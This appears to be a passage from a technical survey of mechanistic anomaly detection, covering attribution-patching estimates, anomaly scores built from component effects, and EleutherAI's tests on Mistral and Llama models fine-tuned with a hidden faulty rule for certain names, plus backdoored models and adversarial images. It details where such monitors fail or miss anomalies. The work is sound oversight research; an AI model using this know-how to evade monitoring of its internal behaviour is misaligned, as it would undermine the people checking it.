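Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), requires the least computation of the newer corrections. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network using special rules for each type of layer. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. On 100 sentences of the John-and-Mary type, it raised the correlation with exact patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. This was the paper's most dramatic result. The improvements were generally largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, so detectors built on attention heads stand to benefit less.

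The rules treat some nonlinear parts of the network as constants. For the smooth variants of ReLU that transformers use, the rule writes the output as the input times a factor and holds the factor fixed. Applied to the first row of the table, the same idea gives $\tanh(3) = 3 \times 0.332$, so the estimated change from moving $a$ from 3 to 0 is −0.995. This is exact only because the reference value is zero. For a ReLU that is switched off, the factor is zero, so the estimate is still zero.

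The rule for attention holds the attention weights fixed, so it gives an estimate of zero for any effect that comes only from changing where a later head attends. This would be a serious limitation if a model switched between normal and abnormal behaviour by redirecting attention.

Another approach is to measure the slope at several points between $a$ and $a'$. With $T$ steps, the estimate becomes

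$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a + \frac{i-0.5}{T}(a'-a)}.$$

With five steps, this gives −0.995 for the first row of the table and 2 for the second, both correct. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also takes the gradient at the middle of each step because, for a smooth function, the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients come closer to the true effect than gradients at the starting point.

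In circuit research, the usual version moves gradually from one prompt to another, so $T$ backward passes are enough for all components. A detector that uses mean ablation has no second prompt. It could move each component's activation separately, but the compute required would again grow with the number of components.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error itself. Writing $\delta = a' - a$, they split it into a second-order term and a remainder:

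$$S(a') - S(a) - \delta\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $S$ and describes how the slope changes. Adding the second-order term to the estimate corrects most of the error when the change is small. For larger changes, they divide the move into steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. A single correction would do little for the examples in the table, since it moves the first estimate only from −0.03 to −0.12 and leaves the second at zero.

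The amount of compute the correction needs is also a problem for detectors. According to Zhang and Wang, the correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes. If a detector computes it separately for each component, it uses more compute than the single forward pass needed to ablate that component exactly.

Their diagnosis of the error may be more useful for detection than the correction. They compared the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function with that of the output as a whole. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Most of the error in a component's estimate therefore comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch.

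### When a detector can tolerate the error

An anomaly score doesn't need accurate effects. It needs estimates that are similar on normal inputs and different on anomalous ones. Suppose that $e(x)$ is the exact effect vector for input $x$ and that the estimate is always

$$\hat{e}(x) = M e(x) + b,$$

with the same invertible matrix $M$ and vector $b$ for every input. The trusted mean and covariance change in step with the estimates, so the Mahalanobis distance is exactly what it would have been with the true effects. An estimate that doubled one component's effect and reversed another's would do no harm. The local outlier factor is less forgiving, because it uses ordinary distances. It is unaffected if every effect doubles, but not if only some of them do.

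Much of the error appears to be stable in this way. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. Each component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another, and the errors were consistently biased in one direction. A detector could therefore ablate the few components with the largest errors exactly, using one forward pass for each, and estimate the effects of the rest.

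The estimation error becomes a problem when it changes with harmless features of the input. Suppose the output is the larger of two redundant signals, $\max(A, B)$, with zero as the reference value, and a change of wording moves the signals from $A = 2.1$, $B = 2$ to $A = 2$, $B = 2.1$. The exact effects of ablating $(A, B)$ barely change, from (−0.1, 0) to (0, −0.1). The estimates jump from (−2.1, 0) to (0, −2.1), because the gradient is 1 for the larger signal and 0 for the other. If the trusted set contains only the first wording, the second looks highly anomalous. If it contains both, the normal range becomes so wide that it may include a real anomaly.

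The same sensitivity can be useful, because if an abnormal process made $B$ the larger signal, the estimates would show the change far more clearly than the exact effects would. Similarly, Nanda noticed that the gradient may still mark a head as important when backup heads hide its exact effect.

Real networks probably have both stable and unstable errors. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation errors depended on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of correcting them. A detector scoring a single input can't average this way. If most of the error comes from the rest of the network, as Zhang and Wang found, a change of topic or difficulty could alter a component's estimate even when its activation and exact effect stay the same. Johnston and colleagues trained their detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, so their experiments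 include a harmless change of this kind.

The approximation can also remove the difference that the detector is meant to find. In the earlier example of a gate with a threshold at zero, suppose an anomalous input gives the gate an activation of −1. Replacing this with the trusted mean of 3 has an exact effect of +3 on the output. The estimated effect is zero, the same as on trusted inputs, because the output is flat on both sides of the threshold. A smoother gate would have a nonzero gradient near the threshold, but the estimate would approach zero as anomalous inputs pushed the activation further past it.

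## Turning component effects into an anomaly score

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate many ablation effects at once, giving a detector a long list of numbers for each input. The detector has to reduce that list to a single anomaly score. EleutherAI developed a procedure for quirky models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a named character thinks a city's population exceeds a certain figure.

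### The procedure

1. Choose the output quantity. EleutherAI used $S(x)$, the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit.
2. Choose the components. EleutherAI used the attention heads and grouped them by layer.
3. Choose the ablation. The simplest one replaces each head's output with that head's mean.
4. Run the model on every trusted prompt, estimate the effect of ablating each head, and collect the estimates for each layer in an effect vector.
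5. Describe the normal range of these vectors. For the Mahalanobis distance, this means computing their mean and covariance matrix.
6. Compute the effect vectors of a new prompt in the same way and score each layer by how far its vector lies from the normal range.
7. Combine the layer scores into one.

Averaging the scores of 32 layers dilutes an anomaly that appears in only one of them. Taking the largest layer score preserves the anomaly but also picks up scores that are high only by chance. If 5% of normal inputs exceed the threshold in any given layer, and the layers are independent, 81% of normal inputs exceed it in at least one of the 32. Real layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the threshold still has to be set on the combined score.

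### An illustration with two heads

In this invented example, a layer has two heads whose effects on trusted inputs average 1.0 and 0.2 logits. The effects have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 (variances of 0.04 and 0.01) and zero covariance.

| Input | Effects | Deviation from the mean, in standard deviations | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0.6, 0.3) | (−2, 1) | $\sqrt{5} = 2.2$ |
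| Anomalous | (0.1, 0.9) | (−4.5, 7) | $\sqrt{69.25} = 8.3$ |

The two effects add up to nearly the same total on both inputs, 0.9 on the harmless one and 1.0 on the anomalous one. The distances differ because the output normally depends mostly on the first head, but on the anomalous input it depends mostly on the second. If trusted effects follow a normal distribution, about 8% of trusted inputs have a larger distance than the harmless input, and practically none have a larger distance than the anomalous one.

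If the two effects had a correlation of 0.8, the harmless input would have a distance of 4.8, because its first effect is below average and its second is above.

This method can give a harmless input a high score because of a head that barely affects the output. Suppose we add a third head whose effect on trusted inputs has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001 logits. A change of topic then makes the head's effect on the harmless input 0.01 logits, which is still negligible but is ten standard deviations from the mean. The harmless input's distance rises to 10.2, above the anomalous input's 8.3, assuming the third head's effect on the anomalous input is zero.

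Effect-based scores are meant to filter out variation that doesn't affect the output. The Mahalanobis distance partly undoes this because it divides each effect by its spread on trusted data, however small that spread is. Many heads could cause this problem. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used attribution patching to find the heads behind features for spatial relations, and found notably high scores for only a small subset of heads.

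One remedy is to add a constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.0025, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.05 logits, the distances in the three-head example become 2.1 and 7.6. This works better for effects than for activations, which have no common unit. Effects are all measured in logits, so the constant sets how small an effect has to be before it stops mattering.

The local outlier factor doesn't have this weakness, because it uses ordinary distances, in which 0.01 logits matters little compared with 0.7. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, effect-based scores did better on average with the local outlier factor than with the Mahalanobis distance. But activation-based scores did too, so rescaling may not be the reason.

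### What each feature set measures

EleutherAI tried several ways of filling the effect vector. For mean ablation, let $a_h$ be the output of head $h$, $\bar a_h$ its mean, and $g_h = \partial S/\partial a_h$ the gradient. Each head then contributes one number:

$$E_h(x) = (\bar a_h - a_h)\cdot g_h.$$

If mean ablation uses the mean activation over the trusted set and the gradient is the same for every input, the average effect over that set is exactly zero. An average of 1.0, as in the illustration, is therefore possible only if the gradient varies with the activation.

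The sign convention matters less. Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out in a forum comment that multiplying an activation by its gradient gives the opposite sign to the effect of zero ablation. But reversing every sign doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, as long as the detector does it for both trusted and new inputs.

The second feature set ablates each head along its top 10 principal components. For a component with unit direction $v_k$, the ablation moves the activation to its mean along that direction and leaves the rest alone. The estimated effect is

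$$E_{h,k}(x) = -\big((a_h-\bar a_h)\cdot v_k\big)\,(v_k\cdot g_h).$$

Adding up these effects over all directions gives the mean-ablation effect, so keeping them separate can reveal changes that cancel within a head. If one direction has an effect of +3 and another −3, mean ablation gives zero for that head, the same as for a head that does nothing unusual.

A head in Mistral 7B, the model in EleutherAI's main experiments, outputs 128 numbers for each token, so ten directions cover only part of its output. If the directions come from trusted data, normal inputs vary most along them, and an abnormal process may use a direction along which normal inputs vary little. Johnston and colleagues list the same ablation for the outputs of MLP layers, which would include components that a head-based score omits.

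The gradient norm, $\lVert g_h\rVert$, measures how sensitive the answer is to a head's activation without replacing that activation. It can reveal a change in dependence that mean ablation misses when the head's activation equals its mean. But a head can push towards "Yes" on one input and "No" on another and have the same gradient norm on both.

Probe shift compares two effects of the same ablation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, and here its weights come from training it to predict the model's final output from an intermediate layer. EleutherAI had used such probes in an earlier detector, which took the probes' predictions at every layer as its features. In the newer method, let $p_i$ be the output of the probe at layer $i$. Each head in an earlier layer contributes the effect on the model's output minus the effect on the probe:

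$$\text{shift}_{h,i}(x) = (\bar a_h-a_h)\cdot\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_h}-\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial a_h}\right).$$

Johnston and colleagues instead describe the feature as an estimate of how much an intervention can reduce the probe's accuracy. The two descriptions agree if the probe matches the model's output before the intervention, because any difference between the two effects is then the size of the probe's error after the intervention.

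Probe shift seems well suited to a model that computes both the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer, then selects one near the end. Suppose a head contributes to the correct answer, and ablating it lowers the probe's output by 2. On a prompt with Alice, the final output also falls by 2, so the shift is zero. On a prompt with Bob, the model discards the correct answer in a later layer, so the final output doesn't change and the shift is $0-(-2)=2$. This works only if the probe, which was trained on Alice's prompts, still tracks the correct answer on Bob's.

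The features may also respond simply to the model reading the name "Bob". In plots for the population dataset, EleutherAI found that the pattern of mean-ablation effects at layer 4 reappeared in the probe-shift features at every layer. It tentatively attributed this to an ablation in layer 1 removing the label "Bob", which affects probes throughout the network. In that case, the features would be just as unusual even if the name had no influence on which rule the model used.

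### Few effects or many activations

Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token. The feature sets therefore differ greatly in size, and the number of variances and covariances the detector must estimate grows with the square of the number of features.

| Feature set | Entries in one vector | Variances and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream activations, one layer | 4,096 | 8,390,656 |
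| Mean ablation or gradient norm, one layer | 32 | 528 |
| Ten principal components per head, kept separate, one layer | 320 | 51,360 |
| Probe shift, probe at layer 16 | 512 | 131,328 |
| Mean ablation, all layers concatenated | 1,024 | 524,800 |

With 1,000 trusted examples, the 4,096 activations can vary in at most 999 directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The detector must either add a constant to the variances or ignore the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,097. Johnston and colleagues ran into this problem with an offline score, the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two normal distributions account for an input, one fitted to the trusted data and the other to the test data. They kept only the directions in which the trusted data vary. Like a score limited to the top principal components, the resulting score can miss a gate that never varies on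 trusted inputs.

An estimated covariance matrix can be inaccurate even when it is invertible. Suppose the effects follow a normal distribution and the detector is fitted to 1,000 trusted examples. With 32 effects, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 32 on the examples used for fitting and 33 on new normal inputs. With 320 effects, the averages are 320 and 472. In the second case, a threshold based on the fitting examples would flag far too many normal inputs, so the practitioner needs separate trusted examples to set the threshold.

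A concentrated anomaly is also easier to notice in a short vector. Suppose the detector estimates the covariance perfectly, the features are uncorrelated, and an anomaly changes two effects as in the two-head illustration. With 32 effects, the squared distance is about 8 standard deviations above its normal average. If the detector also includes the 4,096 activations, and these look normal, the squared distance is only 0.7 standard deviations above its normal average.

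The comparison reverses when an anomaly is widespread. If it moves each of the 4,096 activations by 0.3 standard deviations, the squared distance rises by about 369, which is four times its usual standard deviation. No single activation looks unusual, but together they give strong evidence of an anomaly. Replacing a head's 128 outputs with one effect also discards any difference that doesn't change that effect.

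Concatenating the effects from all layers before scoring lets the Mahalanobis distance use relationships between layers. For example, an effect in layer 5 and another in layer 20 may always rise together on trusted inputs, and a detector that scores each layer separately cannot detect a break in that pattern. But concatenation can again produce too many effects for the available data, because 1,000 examples are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 1,024 effects.

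EleutherAI combined effects with activations in two ways. In the "merge" version, the detector concatenates them before computing the score. If it appends 32 effects to the 4,096 activations of one layer, the effects make up less than 1% of the vector. In the "ensemble" version, the detector computes a separate score for each and averages the two. This gives the effects more influence, but the average depends mostly on whichever score varies more. Rescaling both scores on held-out trusted data would be a simple way to balance them.

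One of EleutherAI's datasets, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, fits this account. With Mahalanobis distances combined over layers, activations had an AUROC of 0.568 and effects had 0.908. The merged score was near chance, at 0.468, while the averaged score, at 0.909, was almost the same as effects alone.

### Choosing settings without labelled anomalies

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that detection would be an ordinary supervised learning problem if labelled anomalies were available. A practitioner could then try every combination of settings and keep the best. With only a trusted set, the practitioner can measure false alarms on normal inputs but not how many anomalies the detector misses.

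The trusted set is most useful for choosing the threshold. EleutherAI set aside a second group of normal examples with the same names and difficulty as the trusted ones but different questions, and a practitioner could set a threshold on a group like this. But the normal test examples had new names and harder questions, so they could exceed the threshold more often. A practitioner could anticipate this by fitting the detector on the easier half of the trusted set and scoring the harder half. If the harder half scores much higher, the detector is responding to difficulty.

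The choice of output quantity depends largely on the task. For a yes-or-no question, the practitioner can check on trusted inputs that the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits matches the model's answer. Free text has no obvious pair of tokens to compare, so the practitioner must choose a quantity without knowing which part of the text an abnormal process would change.

Choosing components is harder. A head that only the abnormal process uses has little or no effect on trusted inputs, so shortening the vector by keeping only the heads that matter on those inputs would discard the most informative head. The same problem arises when choosing principal components. EleutherAI wrote that it had no strong reason to expect either principal components or the connections between components to be a particularly good basis for detecting anomalies.

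Trusted data can supply reference values for the ablation, and a practitioner can compare the gradient estimates with exact ablation on a sample of trusted inputs. Even if the estimates are accurate, the practitioner still has to choose which reference value to use. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a hobby project with Gemma-2-2B in which setting one attention head to zero reduced a sparse-autoencoder feature by 57%, while replacing the head with its mean raised the feature by 7%. This is one head and one feature, but a detector could give that head a large effect or almost none depending on the reference value.

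The choice of scoring rule depends on the shape of the data, which the trusted set shows only partly. If trusted effects form separate groups, the local outlier factor is more natural than distance from a single mean. EleutherAI also tried an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly at random values and gives high scores to points that are isolated after few splits. A practitioner can use held-out trusted inputs to check how much each rule's scores change with its settings, such as the number of neighbours, but not how well the rule separates anomalies from normal inputs.

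Even plotting the anomalies may not show which anomaly score will work. In the population dataset at layer 1, anomalous inputs varied far more than normal ones along the top principal component of the mean-ablation effects, but didn't form a separate group. A UMAP plot, which is designed to place points with similar vectors close together, clearly separated the anomalous inputs from the normal ones. EleutherAI was surprised that the local outlier factor didn't do better on these effects, since it relies on neighbouring points, as UMAP does.

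Of these choices, the choice of layer is most likely to make published results look better than a practitioner could achieve. For many detectors, EleutherAI reports a "best" layer, the one with the highest AUROC averaged over all datasets. Finding it requires the anomaly labels. Results that combine all layers better indicate how a detector would perform in practice. EleutherAI also warns that high accuracy on some datasets depends on settings that may be difficult to tune.

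A practitioner can also create artificial anomalies, for example by training a backdoor into a copy of the model, and choose the settings that detect them best. EleutherAI similarly planned to develop its detectors on Mistral and test them on held-out fine-tuned Llama models. Settings chosen on artificial anomalies should transfer to a real one if it changes the effects in roughly the same layers and directions, but the practitioner cannot check this in advance.

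## Tests on quirky language models

In 2024 and 2025, EleutherAI tested effect-based scores on anomalies that it had trained into two small language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, most effect-based scores detected the anomalies well above chance, but they did slightly worse on average than the best activation-based score when compared on the same datasets. The published averages understate this gap because the averages for effect-based scores include an easy dataset that is missing from the averages for activation-based scores.

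### Two groups of characters

Every prompt asks a yes-or-no question on behalf of a named character. For Alice-like names, the model learns to give the correct answer. For Bob-like names, it learns to follow a faulty rule that is fixed within each dataset and sometimes gives the correct answer.

In an invented example, Bob-like characters add numbers without carrying. They think 27 + 34 is 51, while Alice-like characters think it is 61. Both groups think 21 + 34 is 55. EleutherAI reports separate averages for questions on which the two rules agree and those on which they disagree. The questions with agreement are the purer test of mechanistic anomaly detection, because nobody could discover the faulty rule by checking the model's answers to them.

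Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned both models on each dataset, using easy and hard questions and names from both groups. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned the faulty rule. Training stopped when the loss on held-out examples began to rise, which for some datasets happened before the model treated the two groups differently.

For this reason, EleutherAI dropped two of its original twelve datasets, on authors and capital cities. Five of the remaining ten are arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The other five ask about the populations of cities, the hemispheres they lie in, the sentiment of a text, school science (SciQ), and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

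### Why the names vary

In the original version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained the name "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score by checking for "Alice". On that version, an earlier EleutherAI detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned the faulty rule well.

To remove this shortcut, the researchers made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names, and the test set uses the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test set is new to the detector, so it can no longer tell anomalous prompts from normal ones by whether the name is unfamiliar.

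The extra names made detection harder. Johnston and colleagues found that, for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the names improved the AUROC only on modular addition and in many cases made it much worse on the other datasets. The earlier detector, which used the predictions of linear probes, also did significantly worse. EleutherAI had thought this detector might be relatively unaffected, since a good probe for the model's answer should ignore the specific name.

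The extra names make the shortcut less direct, but a version of it remains. Fine-tuning covered all 32 names, so the model had to learn which group each one belongs to. Its activations may contain a "Bob-like" signal that would be present for all the names in that group and absent from every trusted prompt. A detector that responds to this signal could also flag a Bob-like prompt even if the model ignored the name and answered normally.

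This design probably favours activation-based scores. The trusted set contains only Alice-like prompts, so any internal switch between the two rules should stay in the same position across the set. An activation-based score can then detect a change in the switch without ablation.

### Easy trusted questions and hard test questions

The trusted and test sets also differ in difficulty, which each dataset defines in its own way.

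| Set | Names | Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 4 Alice-like | Correct answer | Easiest quarter |
| Test, normal | 12 other Alice-like | Correct answer | Hardest quarter |
| Test, anomalous | 12 Bob-like | Faulty rule | Hardest quarter |

This setup represents a case where people can check the model's work on easy questions and want to know whether it works the same way on hard ones. It also includes a harmless change that a detector should ignore.

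The AUROC only partly measures whether a detector ignores difficulty. Both groups of test prompts are harder than the trusted ones, so a detector can give every hard question a high score and still get an AUROC of 1, as long as it scores the Bob-like prompts higher than the other test prompts.

Anomalies are also common in the test data, and in each dataset they all come from one faulty rule. Both facts help offline detectors. Johnston and colleagues note that the method behind their quantum entropy score assumes that anomalies are rare. In a deployment with few anomalies, offline detectors could do much worse.

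### Average results on Mistral

The following table gives the main results from EleutherAI's 2024 report. Each figure is an AUROC for anomaly scores that combine all layers, averaged over datasets. The last column is recalculated from the results for individual datasets, using only the nine datasets that have a result in every row.

| Setting | Features | Scoring rule | Published average | Nine shared datasets |
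|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Online | Effects, principal components | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Online | Effects, mean ablation | Local outlier factor | 0.849 | 0.836 |
| Online | Effects, mean ablation | Mahalanobis | 0.805 | 0.790 |
| Online | Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.853 | 0.839 |
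| Online | Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.848 | 0.835 |
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Offline | Effects, principal components | Quantum entropy | 0.840 | 0.831 |
| Offline | Probe shift, layers concatenated | Quantum entropy | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| Offline | Gradient norm | Quantum entropy | 0.688 | 0.680 |

The two columns differ because there are no activation results for squaring. Effect-based scores did very well there, with an AUROC of 0.969 for principal components and the local outlier factor, so including it raises their averages. Activations' lead over the best online score from effects or probe shift grows from 0.018 to 0.032 when only the nine shared datasets are counted. If activations had scored 1 on squaring, as they did with the Mahalanobis distance on the other four arithmetic datasets, their average over all ten would be 0.884.

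Activations with the Mahalanobis distance lead principal-component effects with the local outlier factor by an average of 0.032, which is weak evidence that activations are better in general. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.18 across the nine datasets, so the standard error of the average is about 0.06, twice the lead. Activations scored higher on seven of the nine datasets, but effects scored 0.37 higher on NLI.

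Activations' lead over effects comes entirely from the arithmetic datasets. On the four arithmetic datasets with results for both, activations averaged 1.000 and effects 0.926. On the other five datasets, activations averaged 0.768 and effects 0.769.

On the other hand, the comparison gives effects more chances to score well. EleutherAI's table has eleven online averages for effects or probe shift alone and only three for activations alone, and the highest of eleven scores tends to overstate performance more than the highest of three. A practitioner without labelled anomalies could not tell which variant scores highest, and could choose a much worse one. For example, scoring the principal-component effects by the Mahalanobis distance instead of the local outlier factor lowers their average on the nine datasets from 0.839 to 0.659.

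The performance of activations also depends on whether the detector combines layers. With a single layer, the average AUROC over layers and the nine datasets is 0.739 for activations with the Mahalanobis distance. It is 0.791 for principal-component effects and 0.793 for probe shift, both with the local outlier factor. If these averages cover similar layers, a practitioner who had to pick one layer without knowing which worked best would have done better with effects. Combining layers adds 0.13 to the average for activations but only about 0.05 for effects and probe shift, which puts activations ahead.

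Choosing the best layer would not have closed the gap. Principal-component effects with the local outlier factor did best at layer 25, where they averaged 0.849 on the nine datasets, still below 0.871.

### Questions on which both rules agree

Principal-component effects with the local outlier factor scored lower than activations with the Mahalanobis distance even when the output looked normal, which is where the argument for effect-based scores suggests they should be especially useful. On questions where the correct rule and the faulty one give the same answer, the effects averaged 0.835 over the nine datasets and the activations 0.866. On questions where the two rules give different answers, the averages were 0.822 and 0.856.

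Both kinds of score therefore worked about as well when the rules gave the same answer as when they differed. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection as a whole, because it means the detectors were not simply detecting wrong answers. It does not support the idea that effects have a special advantage when the rules agree, since activations led by about the same amount either way. The possible "Bob-like" signal would explain the good results equally well, since it should be present in both cases.

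### Offline detection and gradient norms

Using the test batch improved detection with activations but did not raise the best score for effects. With quantum entropy, the average for activations rose from 0.871 online to 0.936 offline, while the best score for effects went from 0.839 to 0.831. The offline gap of 0.105, about twice its standard error, is the clearest difference between activations and effects in these experiments. Activations did better on eight of the nine datasets.

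EleutherAI's 2024 report says that offline detectors could use the unlabelled test set. A later EleutherAI update instead says that they had access to easy normal and easy anomalous examples. In that case, a detector would also have to apply what it found on easy questions to hard ones, so what 0.936 measures depends on which description is accurate.

Gradient norms did much worse than estimated effects. Their average offline AUROC on the nine datasets was 0.680, against 0.831 for principal-component effects. For the online setting, EleutherAI reports results only for single layers. Averaged over layers and the nine datasets, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.606 with gradient norms and 0.712 with mean-ablation effects. Detection therefore worked better when the scores reflected how far, and in which direction, each head's activation was from its mean, as well as how sensitive the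 answer was to that head.

### Combined features and other baselines

Effects could still be useful if they catch anomalies that activations miss, and the 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues gives some reason to think they do. Across models, datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the AUROC of the local outlier factor on activations, but only 0.60 with the AUROC of the local outlier factor on effects. In a number of cases, activations were at chance while effects did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common.

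Simple combinations of feature sets did worse than activations alone, which averaged 0.871 on the nine datasets. Concatenating activations with mean-ablation effects gave an average of 0.850. Averaging the anomaly scores from those two feature sets gave 0.830, and averaging the scores from activations and probe shift gave 0.841. All of these used the Mahalanobis distance, which was poorly suited to effects, so a combination that scored each feature set by the rule that suits it might have done better.

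EleutherAI also tried two detectors that use neither effects nor distances between activations. One repeated each question after suggesting that an answer was "No", then measured how much the model's answer shifted. Its average AUROC was 0.506, no better than chance. The other was a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, in case the faulty rules looked like misconceptions internally. It averaged 0.642 on the six datasets with results. Detectors using effects averaged 0.84, well above both, though those using activations did as well or better.

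### The 2025 paper

Johnston and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They write that effect-based detectors were worse overall than activation-based ones. For Mistral with the local outlier factor, however, their average for effects is slightly higher, at 0.850 compared with 0.846 for activations.

The reason is again that the averages cover different datasets. The average for activations omits the squaring dataset, and on the nine shared datasets the average for effects falls to 0.837. But those nine include modular addition, which the authors list among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn quirky behaviour. They say they excluded such cases, but the published averages match the appendix only if modular addition is included. Without modular addition, effects again have a higher average than activations.

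The Llama averages have a similar problem. They cover all ten datasets, including SciQ and hemispheres, which the paper lists as failures for Llama. Elsewhere, the paper adds NLI to that list. The next table shows how leaving out these datasets changes the averages for the local outlier factor.

| Model and datasets | Activations | Effects | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, as published | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
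| Mistral, nine shared datasets | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Mistral, nine without modular addition | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Llama, as published | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama, without SciQ, hemispheres and NLI | 0.843 | 0.829 | 0.848 |

With this scoring rule, the three feature sets differ by at most 0.02 on the datasets that the models had learned, and their order changes with the model.

The case for activations in the online setting therefore depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which works better with activations than with effects. On Llama, activations averaged 0.741 with this rule and effects 0.639. Leaving out the three failed datasets raises these averages to 0.857 and 0.703, and activations with the Mahalanobis distance still narrowly have the highest average.

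On Mistral, the result for this detector is less certain. Its average was 0.871 in 2024, but Johnston and colleagues give 0.816. Their appendix has no results for it with all layers combined, and neither its average over single layers (0.757) nor its average at layer 25 (0.836) matches 0.816. If 0.816 were the right value for the combined layers, activations' lead in the 2024 online results would fall from 0.032 to 0.007, but their much larger offline lead would not change.

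Other results also changed between the two publications. For mean-ablation effects with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the average AUROC rose from 0.805 to 0.827, and the AUROC on the hemisphere dataset rose from 0.666 to 0.814. The detector appears to be the same in both publications, so these changes are another reason not to read much into differences of 0.02 or 0.03.

### Llama

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B to check its detectors. In its later update, it reports that detection worked about as well as on Mistral for arithmetic but poorly for everything else, with every method. With the local outlier factor, activations averaged 0.967 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.556 on the other five, while effects averaged 0.932 and 0.528.

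Part of this failure is unsurprising, because a detector can't find an anomaly that the model never learned. But Llama did learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the population and sentiment datasets, and detection was poor there too. Activations with the local outlier factor averaged 0.53 on these two datasets, and effects averaged 0.57. On sentiment, effect-based methods, especially probe shift, did substantially better than activations. EleutherAI took this as evidence that attribution patching can work where activations fail, but added that it usually doesn't.

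The update also describes two attempts to find a better representation of Llama's activations. One used a sparse autoencoder, and the other used a normalising flow, a network trained to map activations to a simple distribution without losing information. Both were trained on the original Llama model, before fine-tuning. Johnston and colleagues report averages of 0.729 and 0.737 for two scores based on the autoencoder and 0.737 for the Mahalanobis distance after the flow, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

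These tests used the autoencoder features' activations rather than the effects of ablating them. They therefore do not settle EleutherAI's suggestion that the same features might be active for both groups of names while interventions on them had different effects.

EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging, because these methods might not reliably detect unusual behaviour that matters in practice. It lowered the priority of mechanistic anomaly detection and planned to return to the problem only with a significantly new approach.

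### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also ran an exploratory test on image classifiers, using adversarial images as the anomalies. These images exploit weaknesses the classifier already has, rather than a faulty rule the researchers trained into it, so they are a more natural kind of anomaly than the answers of a Bob-like character.

The test compared a standard classifier with a robust one, which is designed to resist adversarial changes to images. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to activations detected adversarial images in the standard classifier with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance in the robust classifier. Detection based on the effects of ablating principal components varied greatly between layers in the standard classifier. In the robust classifier, it was slightly better than chance and fairly consistent across layers.

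For the robust classifier, effects contained some information about the anomaly, while activations scored in the same way apparently did not. The advantage was too small for a useful monitor, and it comes from one exploratory comparison. EleutherAI did not test images designed to fool both the detector and the classifier.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between effects and activations on newer or larger models. Keenan and colleagues compared their 2026 coupling score with four other detectors on backdoored language models, but all four use activations, so their work does not show whether effect-based scores would do better or worse than activations on those backdoors. They also applied their score to EleutherAI's quirky models and reported that it separates examples both by the answer the model gave and by the mechanism associated with each character.

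## Why the results were inconsistent

Activations and effects performed very differently on individual datasets, which averages over datasets hide. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, using the Mahalanobis distance with all layers combined, activations had an AUROC of 0.568 on natural language inference (NLI), while mean-ablation effects had 0.908. On modular addition, activations did better, with 1.000 compared to 0.815 for effects. Activations also did better on sentiment, with 0.687 compared to 0.404, so effects did worse than random guessing. On SciQ, the school-science dataset, both were fairly close to chance, with 0.595 for activations and 0.548 for effects.

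The published figures are detailed enough to test most of the obvious explanations, and none of them accounts for all four results.

### Weak or missing anomalies

A detector can't find a faulty rule that the model doesn't follow. EleutherAI used a quirkiness coefficient to check whether the model followed both characters, Alice and Bob. For Alice-like prompts, EleutherAI subtracted the model's loss on Alice's labels from its loss on Bob's, and for Bob-like prompts it did the reverse. The coefficient is the smaller of the two differences, so it is negative if the model fits the wrong character's labels better on either type of prompt.

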